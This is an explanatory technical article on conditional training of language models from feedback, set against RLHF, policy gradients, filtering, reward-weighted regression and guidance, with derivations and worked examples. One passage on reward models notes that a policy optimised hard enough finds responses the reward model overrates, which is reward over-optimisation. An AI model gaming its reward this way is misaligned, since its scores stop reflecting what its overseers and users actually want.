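# Conditional training on feedback: teaching language models from scores and critiques without optimising a reward

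## Feedback that has no gradient, and the usual ways to learn from it

Conditional training on feedback is a way of fine-tuning a language model on responses that a person or a program has already judged. The developer puts the judgement (a label such as "good" or "bad", a number, or a written critique) before the response in the model's input, and trains the model to predict the response as it would predict any other text. When using the model, the developer puts a favourable judgement in the same place and lets the model continue from there. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which turns the judgement into a number and adjusts the model so that its responses score higher. Both methods address the problem that neural networks learn by following derivatives, which the people, compilers and test suites that judge responses do not supply.

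### The next-token loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for the response, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, factorise the probability of the whole response as

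$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Below, $y_{<t}$ is short for the tokens before position $t$. Researchers often borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning here and call the distribution $\pi_\theta$ a policy. The text so far is then the state, and the next token is the action.

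Ordinary training takes a fixed collection of prompts and responses and minimises the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The tokens are fixed data, but their probabilities depend smoothly on the weights, so backpropagation (the chain rule applied backwards through the network) gives an exact gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The loss doesn't take quality into account, so minimising it raises the probability of a wrong answer in the training data as readily as that of a right one.

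### Where the gradient stops

Suppose that a developer has a rater, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$, and wants the model to score higher. The developer can't differentiate the score with respect to the response, and then the response with respect to the weights, because neither derivative exists in a usable form.

In *NeuroMAS* (2026), where several language models exchange messages and train on a shared reward, a generated program earns 1 if it passes the task's unit tests and 0 if it fails. Deleting one bracket can change the score from 1 to 0, while most edits to a failing program leave it at 0. Because the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps elsewhere, it doesn't indicate which small change would help. A human rater's scores are even harder to optimise, since nobody has a formula for how a person assigns them.

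The response is the other obstacle, even when the rater is a differentiable neural network. The model outputs probabilities, and a sampler then draws one token. A slight change in the weights either leaves that token unchanged or swaps it for another. There is no intermediate word between "cat" and "dog", so the gradient can't pass through the sampling step. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) needs the gradient of a safety score and uses a differentiable judge model to get it, but still has to work around the sampled tokens. The researchers replace each token with a Gumbel-softmax vector, a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. They compute it by adding random noise to the model's raw token scores and sharpening the result until one entry dominates. They also need a conversion step because the judge and the model use different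 vocabularies.

Such relaxations have a price. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which concerns image generators that emit discrete tokens, classes the Gumbel-softmax gradient as biased and noisy, and the sampling-based gradient described below as unbiased but with prohibitive variance over hundreds or thousands of tokens. (The analysis serves to motivate a third estimator, so it is not a neutral comparison, but the trade-off is a familiar one.)

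Image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture through a series of continuous adjustments. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) surveys methods that carry the gradient of a reward from the finished image back through every adjustment to the weights. If the reward has no derivative, researchers can fit a differentiable neural network to approximate it, and the gradient can then reach the weights. This is not enough for text, because the gradient still cannot pass directly through the sampling of discrete tokens.

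### Policy gradients

The score of one sampled response has no usable gradient, but the average score over all responses does. Reinforcement learning rests on this. For a single prompt the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

and the scores in this sum are constants. The weights enter only through the probabilities, which are smooth. The derivation in *KDRL* (2025) then takes three lines, using the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

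$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so the developer can estimate it by sampling. The developer generates some responses, has the rater score them, and adjusts the weights to make each response more likely in proportion to its score. The rater only has to return a number. This update is the policy gradient, and its simplest implementation is the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE.

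The gradient estimate is noisy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) attributes the noise to the small number of samples behind each update and notes that it grows when most scores are 0 or 1. The standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the response. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate much less noisy. The most useful baseline is the policy's average reward for the same prompt. The reward minus this baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response is than the policy's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

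Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains an additional network to predict that average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, does without the network. It samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the advantage of response $j$ as

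$$\hat A_j=\frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65. If all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to questions on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and the variant Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. Lambert points out that this also removes the extra weight from a hard question that only one sample gets right, which may be just the kind worth learning from.

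Any method that learns from a model's own samples also needs some of those samples to be worth rewarding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial task that rewarded a model only if its output contained one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start, learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The paper reports that a graded reward, which credits partial resemblance to the target, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, so the limit is specific to all-or-nothing scores.

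### Reward models and the KL penalty

Policy gradients need a score for every sampled response, and people are too slow and too expensive to provide them all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model to score the responses instead. Lambert describes the sequence that OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a base model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect human comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model with a policy-gradient algorithm on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its responses.

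The reward model $\hat r$ learns from pairs in which a person preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_+)-\hat r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. It is a smooth loss and an easy one to optimise, but the result only approximates what people think, and a policy that pursues it hard enough will find responses which the reward model overrates. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, names this over-optimisation as the main reason for adding a penalty on distance from the starting model:

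$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ made unlikely. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers the intuition that penalising the divergence helps because it indicates how well the existing data cover the policy's current responses, and a reward model is less reliable outside its data. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

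The penalty has become less common. Lambert observes that many developers switch it off entirely when an automatic checker of mathematics or code replaces the reward model.

### Filtering

A much simpler method, called filtering or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, uses the feedback only to choose training data. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps those that got good feedback, and fine-tunes on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Successful versions have sampled between 10 and 30 responses per prompt, sometimes more. DeepSeek used it late in the training of its reasoning model R1 to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

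Selecting responses by score alone, regardless of prompt, tends to drop the prompts that the model handles worst. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps all five prompts, but taking the five best responses overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

Filtering is closely related to reinforcement learning. When scores are 0 or 1 and the samples come fresh from the current model, the term $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ is zero for every failed response and equals the ordinary next-token gradient for every success. One filtering step is therefore a policy-gradient step without a baseline, up to scale. Filtering makes no use of the failures, which *Bridging the Gap* lists as the method's main drawback because the discarded responses may hold useful information.

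### Feedback as part of the input

Conditional training uses the ordinary next-token loss and trains on bad answers as well as good ones. Suppose two answers are sampled to the question of whether 91 is prime. The rater labels "No, 91 is 7 times 13" good and "Yes, 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself" bad. Each training text consists of the label, the question and the answer. Training minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $f$ is the feedback, and the loss counts only the answer's tokens. The optimiser treats the label as constant input text, so no gradient has to pass through the rater or the sampler. Training makes the wrong answer more likely after "bad" and the right one more likely after "good". When using the model, the developer puts "good" before a new question, and ideally the model responds as the reference model would, but only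 with answers that would have been labelled good.

Since $f$ can be any text, the rater doesn't have to reduce an opinion to a number. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of a verbal judgement reaches the model, from preference learning, which passes on a single scalar, to conditioning on the critique, which can preserve every word.

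### Origins before 2022

Training on labelled text is older than its use for feedback. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used the name "conditional training" for a method they credited to work from 2016 to 2018. They annotated each line of dialogue with an attribute, gave the annotation to the model as an additional input, and minimised the same cross-entropy loss. Their chatbot had eleven settings for how often it asked questions. Setting 3, for instance, called for a question mark in 30% of its utterances. Their attempt to control repetition this way failed because the training data held too few repetitive examples for the model to learn what the setting meant.

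In *CTRL*, published the same year, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) scaled the idea up to a 1.63-billion-parameter model. They took control codes for style, content and task from structure that already came with the raw text, and placed one at the start of each training document. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) reports that conditional training produces high-quality output, but that developers must fix the control variables in advance and retrain the model for each new one.

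These labels described what a text was like. Conditioning on how well an attempt went comes from robotics and game playing. In Hindsight Experience Replay (2017), Andrychowicz and colleagues worked with simulated robot arms that almost never reached their targets, and so almost never earned a reward. They stored each failed attempt a second time, replacing the original goal with a position the attempt had reached, so that it counted as a success at the new goal.

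Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) extended the relabelling from goals to rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions. Schmidhuber proposed giving the agent the desired reward as a command and training it to predict the action, using supervised learning on its past behaviour. Kumar, Peng and Levine arrived at nearly the same scheme that year in Reward-Conditioned Policies. They argued that a mediocre attempt, though a poor example of how to do the task well, is a perfect example of how to obtain a mediocre reward. They conditioned on either the total reward or the advantage.

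Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) connected this line of work to language modelling with the Decision Transformer. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on recorded play in which the sum of rewards still to come preceded each state and action. To get good play, they entered a high sum at the start and subtracted each reward as it arrived. The model needed neither a policy gradient nor a value network. A language model is already a sequence predictor of this kind, so applying the method to text required attaching ratings to responses but no new architecture.

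## The conditional loss and the distribution it learns

Conditional training puts a rating in front of each response, so that a developer can later ask the model for a good response. Under ideal conditions, it follows from probability theory that the model learns exactly the reference model's distribution, with each response reweighted by the probability that the rater would give it the requested feedback.

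### The procedure

For each prompt $x$, the reference model generates a response $y$, and the rater returns feedback $c$ (written $f$ above). Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives much of the derivation below, use written critiques as feedback and place each one before the prompt, between special markers. The developer then copies the reference model's weights into a new model and trains it to minimise

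$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the collected prompts, responses and feedback, and the sum covers only the response's tokens. When using the model, the developer samples from $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)$, where $c^+$ is a favourable condition such as "good".

In training, the rater sees the response before giving feedback, so the feedback depends on the response. When the model is used, the developer fixes the feedback in advance, and the response depends on it. Conditional training teaches the model to predict the response from the feedback, which is the reverse of what a reward model does. Luo and colleagues liken this to inverse dynamics, the robotics term for working out which action led to a known outcome.

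### The optimum is a posterior

Let $p(c\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the rater gives feedback $c$ to response $y$. The rater may be inconsistent, in which case this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Since the reference model writes the response and the rater then judges it, the two together have the joint distribution

$$P(y,c\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y).$$

Bayes' rule turns this into the distribution of responses among those that received feedback $c$:

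$$P(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)},\qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y').$$

In Bayesian terms the reference model is the prior, the feedback is the evidence, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the posterior. To see that training leads there, take the average loss for one prompt and add and subtract $\log P(y\mid x,c)$:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,c)\big]}_{\text{does not depend on }\theta}+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c\mid x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)\Big].$$

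Since a KL divergence is never negative, the loss reaches its minimum when $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)=P(y\mid x,c)$ for every kind of feedback that occurs in the data. The loss does not constrain the model's behaviour for feedback that never occurs, so that behaviour depends on how the model generalises.

The outer average in this expression weights each condition by how often the rater gave it. Luo and colleagues point out that any other weighting that covers the same feedback would have the same optimum. A developer whose rater seldom says "good" can therefore repeat the good examples without changing what a perfect model would learn. The weighting does affect an imperfect model, which fits common conditions better than rare ones.

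The rater judges only finished responses, yet the model has to choose a first token. Dividing the posterior probability of one more token by the reference model's probability for it resolves this:

$$\frac{P(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\frac{P(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}{P(c\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $P(c\mid x,y_{\le t})$ is the probability that the response will receive feedback $c$, averaged over all the ways the reference model might finish it. Suppose that a partial response has a 25% chance of ending up "good", and that a certain next word raises the chance to 50%. Conditioning on "good" then makes that word twice as likely as it is under the reference model. The conditional loss therefore trains the model to forecast the rating implicitly at every token, even though nobody rated partial responses.

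A developer could sample from the same posterior without training, by generating responses until the rater approves one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, class this kind of filtering as a sampling-based way of reaching a posterior. Filtering is exact, but it needs the rater at every use and takes $1/P(c^+\mid x)$ attempts on average. Conditional training does the rating and extra computation once, in advance, but it only approximates the posterior.

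### The matching reinforcement-learning problem

The same posterior solves a problem of the kind that RLHF poses, with a reward and a penalty on distance from the reference model. Let the reward be $\log p(c^+\mid x,y)$, the log of the chance that the rater gives the favourable feedback, and set the penalty's coefficient to 1. Writing both terms as one average gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p(c^+\mid x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
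&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c^+\mid x,y)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]\\
&=\log P(c^+\mid x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,c^+)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses Bayes' rule again to replace the numerator with $P(c^+\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c^+)$. The first term in that line doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the posterior, which makes the divergence zero.

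Korbak and colleagues give the general form of this result. For any reward $r$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Conditional training corresponds to one member of this family, and the developer gets no say in which. The reward has to be the logarithm of the approval chance, which is harsh on unpopular answers: a response that the rater approves 90% of the time scores −0.1, one at 10% scores −2.3, and one at 0.1% scores −6.9. The coefficient $\beta$ has to be 1.

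With an automatic checker, the approval chance is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward for a wrong answer is minus infinity. The posterior is then the reference model restricted to correct answers, which keep their relative probabilities. Luo and colleagues note that this distribution also maximises the fraction of correct answers when there is no penalty. So does every other distribution over correct answers, including one that always gives the same correct answer.

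Korbak and colleagues worry that reward maximisation makes a language model's distribution collapse. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and they stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A posterior doesn't collapse in this way, because it keeps the reference model's probabilities as a factor.

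### Four answers

To get a sense of the sizes involved, suppose that the reference model gives one of four answers to a prompt, and that the rater approves each answer with a fixed probability. Multiplying the probability of an answer by its chance of approval gives how often it both appears and gets the label "good". Dividing each product by their total, 0.34, gives the distribution under the condition "good". The last column repeats the calculation with the chance of disapproval.

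| Answer | Reference probability | Chance of "good" | Product | Given "good" | Given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.265 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.353 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.265 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.118 | 0.545 |

The reference model earns approval 34% of the time. Under the condition "good", the rate is $0.265\times0.9+0.353\times0.6+0.265\times0.3+0.118\times0.1$, or about 54%. Under "bad", it is about 24%.

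So even a perfectly trained model, when asked for a good answer, gives one the rater disapproves of 46% of the time. The rater sometimes approves the weaker answers, so they appear among the examples labelled "good", and the model reproduces them as often as they appear there. A policy that maximised approval would always give answer 1 and score 0.9.

### How far one round can go

There is a simple formula for the improvement. Write $a(y)$ for the approval chance of response $y$, and $m$ for its average under the reference model, which is $P(\text{good}\mid x)$. The new approval rate is the average of $a$ under the posterior, so

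$$\sum_y\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(y)}{m}\,a(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[a^2]}{m},$$

and subtracting the old rate gives

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[a^2]-m^2}{m}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{m}.$$

In the example the mean of $a^2$ is 0.184, so the variance is $0.184-0.34^2=0.0684$, and dividing by 0.34 gives a gain of 0.20.

Approval can't fall, because a variance is never negative. It rises only if the reference model produces responses that differ in how likely the rater is to call them good. If the rater labelled a random 34% of responses "good", every $a(y)$ would be 0.34, the variance would be zero, and conditioning would not raise approval. If the rater is perfectly consistent, each $a(y)$ is 0 or 1, the variance is $m(1-m)$, and the gain is $1-m$, which brings approval to 1.

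The distance that the model moves from the reference has a ceiling. Since the posterior multiplies each reference probability by $a(y)/m$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,\text{good})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y P(y\mid x,\text{good})\,\log\frac{a(y)}{m}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{m},$$

because no approval chance exceeds 1. For the same reason no single response can become more than $1/m$ times as likely as before. In the example the divergence is 0.28 against a ceiling of $\log(1/0.34)=1.08$, and answer 1 becomes 2.6 times as likely against a limit of 2.9. The ceiling is reached exactly when the rater is consistent.

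One round of training can therefore change the model only by a limited amount, which depends on how common good feedback is. If only 1% of responses earn good feedback, the limit rises to 4.6, but the developer then has few examples for teaching the model what the condition means. To change the model further, the developer can collect new responses from the improved model and train again, or strengthen the condition at sampling time.

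### Forward and reverse KL

The derivation involves two KL divergences that differ in the order of their arguments. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)$, usually called the reverse KL, where $\pi$ is the model and $P$ is the target. Training on the next-token loss minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the forward KL. Both are zero only when the model matches the target, so a model flexible enough to match it would do so under either objective.

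Conditional training uses the forward KL because the reverse KL requires a probability that isn't available. To estimate the reverse KL, the developer would have to sample responses from the current model and compute $\log p(c^+\mid x,y)$ for each one. A person who writes "correct, but wordy" about an answer supplies one sample of feedback. Luo and colleagues point out that the developer can't compute the probability that this person would have written a wholly favourable critique instead. The forward KL is an average over the target distribution, and the collected pairs of responses and feedback are already samples from that distribution.

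The choice matters when the model can't fit the target exactly. In the forward KL, each response contributes $P(y)\log\big(P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)\big)$, which grows without limit as the model's probability for a response in the data approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a floor under the model's probabilities across the whole training set, a property called "mass-covering". In the reverse KL, the model's own probability multiplies the logarithm, so a response that the model never gives contributes nothing, however likely it is under the target. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, notes that a policy can therefore collapse onto one kind of output (a mode) without being penalised for dropping the others.

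Suppose the target gives probability 0.49 to each of two good answers and 0.02 to a bad one, and the model can represent only two distributions.

| Distribution | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

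The forward KL is lower for the even spread, which includes both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. The reverse KL is lower for the concentrated distribution, which is nearly always right but almost never gives answer B.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same trade-off in the training of reasoning models: the forward KL preserves diversity but leaves some probability on low-reward responses. It uses a family of divergences with a parameter that adjusts between the forward and reverse KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the reference model restricted to correct answers as the natural target when scores are 0 or 1. It rejects the reverse KL to that target as unworkable; this divergence is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. It also traces the loss of diversity in standard training to the reverse KL, and suggests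 that a forward-KL objective could in principle avoid it. For conditional training, this means that a model too weak to tell good responses from bad will tend to produce a mixture of both when the developer requests "good", whereas an equally weak policy trained by reinforcement learning will tend to repeat a few safe responses.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence from the target is at most $\delta$, the total probability of any set of responses differs from its target value by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so the approval rate falls short of the ideal by at most that much. With $\delta=0.02$ the shortfall is at most 0.1. But the divergence covers whole responses, so small errors add up over their length. A model with a divergence of 0.001 per token has $\delta=0.5$ on a 500-token response, and the bound is then almost useless because it allows a shortfall of 0.5.

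### Filtering and the bad examples

With two labels, the conditional loss for a prompt splits into two parts:

$$L=m\,L_{\text{good}}+(1-m)\,L_{\text{bad}},$$

where $L_{\text{good}}$ is the average next-token loss on the responses labelled "good" and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the average on the rest. A developer who filters discards the second part and minimises the first, without a label in the input. The responses that survive the filter have the distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(y)/m$, which is the posterior for "good". Filtering and conditional training therefore have the same target, and the gain formula and the ceiling on the KL divergence apply equally to both.

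Bad examples therefore can't improve the ideal optimum. If the model had unlimited capacity and data, what it learned after "bad" would not affect what it wrote after "good". Any benefit must come from using one set of weights for both conditions and training it on limited data. In the four-answer example, filtering discards 66% of the samples. Those responses still contain information about the subject and the form of answers, and seeing them under the "bad" label may help the model learn what separates the two groups. Sharing weights also creates a risk that habits learned from bad examples will appear in responses under the good condition.

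There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In Luo and colleagues' own first-round test on mathematics problems, conditional training came out slightly behind filtering. *ROVE* (2026) reports the opposite for a humanoid robot that learned to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. The same learned critic scored the robot's recorded actions for both methods. One policy trained on all the actions, each labelled positive or negative, while the other imitated only those above a threshold. The labelled policy had the higher average success rate, which the researchers credit partly to the use of negative examples. But each policy had only 20 trials on one task and 30 on the other. The labelled policy also used guidance (explained below), which widens the gap between the two conditions at sampling time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the negative examples from that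 of guidance.

### Weighted regression

A middle course between keeping a response and discarding it is to keep everything and weight it. Reward-weighted regression trains on the reference model's responses with the ordinary next-token loss, but multiplies each response's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. The usual weight is exponential:

$$L_{\mathrm{WR}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

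Weighted regression with weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ has an optimum proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the same formula that Korbak and colleagues give for KL-regularised reinforcement learning. If the weight were the approval chance $a(y)$ instead, the optimum would be the posterior over responses given the label "good". Filtering is then a noisy version of weighted regression, because it keeps each response with probability $a(y)$ instead of weighting it by $a(y)$.

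Weighted regression lets the developer control how far the model moves by choosing $\beta$, but strong settings make little use of most of the data. For the same four answers, with the approval chance as the reward and $\beta=0.1$, the weights are $e^9$, $e^6$, $e^3$ and $e^1$, or roughly 8,100, 400, 20 and 3. Answer 1 makes up 10% of the samples but carries 90% of the total weight. The approval rate at the optimum reaches 0.87, but the model learns almost entirely from a tenth of the data.

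Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, raise this objection in their paper on the robot model $\pi^*_{0.6}$. They describe weighted regression as in effect a kind of filtered imitation, and instead train on every action with a label for its advantage. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, measured how strongly each example in a training batch affected the model's weights. The effect was uneven under weighted regression and much more even under conditional training, which counts every example equally.

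Frans and colleagues also compared the two methods on 17 simulated robot and maze tasks. Both methods used diffusion models to generate actions and relied on the same value estimates. The conditional policy scored higher than the weighted one on 14 tasks, lower on two, and the same on one. They tuned both methods, and on several tasks the scores varied more between random seeds than between methods, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. They had to train a new model for each value of $\beta$ in weighted regression, but they could change the conditional policy's strength after training.

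### The guidance weight

That number is the guidance weight, and Bayes' rule supplies its formula. Rearranging the posterior gives

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{p(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)},$$

so the ratio of the conditional model to the reference model is proportional to the chance that the rater gives feedback $c$. A developer who has both models has an implicit estimate of the rater's behaviour and can apply it more than once. Raising the ratio to a power $w$ gives

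$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)^{w}.$$

Frans and colleagues write the weight as $w$. Amin and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which is easily confused with the KL penalty's coefficient. The weight is the reciprocal of that coefficient, since $\pi_w$ is the best policy for the reward $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ under a KL penalty with coefficient $1/w$. A weight of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives plain conditioning, and larger weights move the policy further from the reference.

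The developer can train a single network to learn both distributions by leaving the feedback out of a random share of the training examples (Frans and colleagues use 10%). The network learns the reference distribution from these examples and the conditional distribution from the rest.

In the four-answer example, a weight of 2 raises approval from 0.54 to 0.68 and increases the divergence from the reference model from 0.28 to 0.75. A second exact round of conditional training would raise approval by the same amount. In this idealised setting, a larger weight never lowers approval, because the rate at which approval changes with $w$ is the covariance of $a$ and $\log a$, which cannot be negative since $\log a$ increases with $a$. As $w$ tends to infinity, the distribution approaches one that always gives answer 1. Similarly, Frans and colleagues prove that, for sequences of actions, multiplying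 the reference policy by any non-negative function that increases with the advantage never makes the policy worse if the advantages are correct and the sampling is exact.

In their experiments with goals as the condition and a fixed weight of 3, the success rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze and from 13% to 37% on a task of moving a cube using camera images. In a maze with teleporters, it fell from 46% to 41%.

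Frans and colleagues report one result that doesn't follow from the theory. If the label is a fixed function of the response, $p(c\mid x,y)$ is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. They used such a label in their comparison with weighted regression, and the weight could still improve performance. A plausible explanation is that a trained network learns a smoothed version of the sharp boundary between the labels, so its ratio takes values in between.

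*ROVE* starts from the bad condition instead of the reference model and extrapolates towards the good one. For a weight of $w$ this amounts to

$$\pi(y\mid x,\text{bad})^{1-w}\,\pi(y\mid x,\text{good})^{w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{a(y)^{w}}{\big(1-a(y)\big)^{w-1}}.$$

At $w=1$ this is plain conditioning again. At $w=2$ approval in the four-answer example is 0.82, compared with 0.68 for guidance from the reference model. It is higher because the formula divides by the chance of a bad label as well as multiplying by the chance of a good one. Filtering doesn't allow this, since it never trains a bad condition.

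### Guidance one token at a time

A language model can't apply the guidance formula to whole responses, because that would mean comparing every possible response before writing the first word. In practice the developer applies it to each token:

$$q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z_t(y_{<t})}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{w}.$$

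Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole-response formula divided by the product of all the normalising constants $Z_t(y_{<t})$. Each constant depends on the tokens already chosen, so the product differs from one response to another and distorts their relative probabilities. With plain conditioning ($w=1$), every constant is 1 and the rule is exact.

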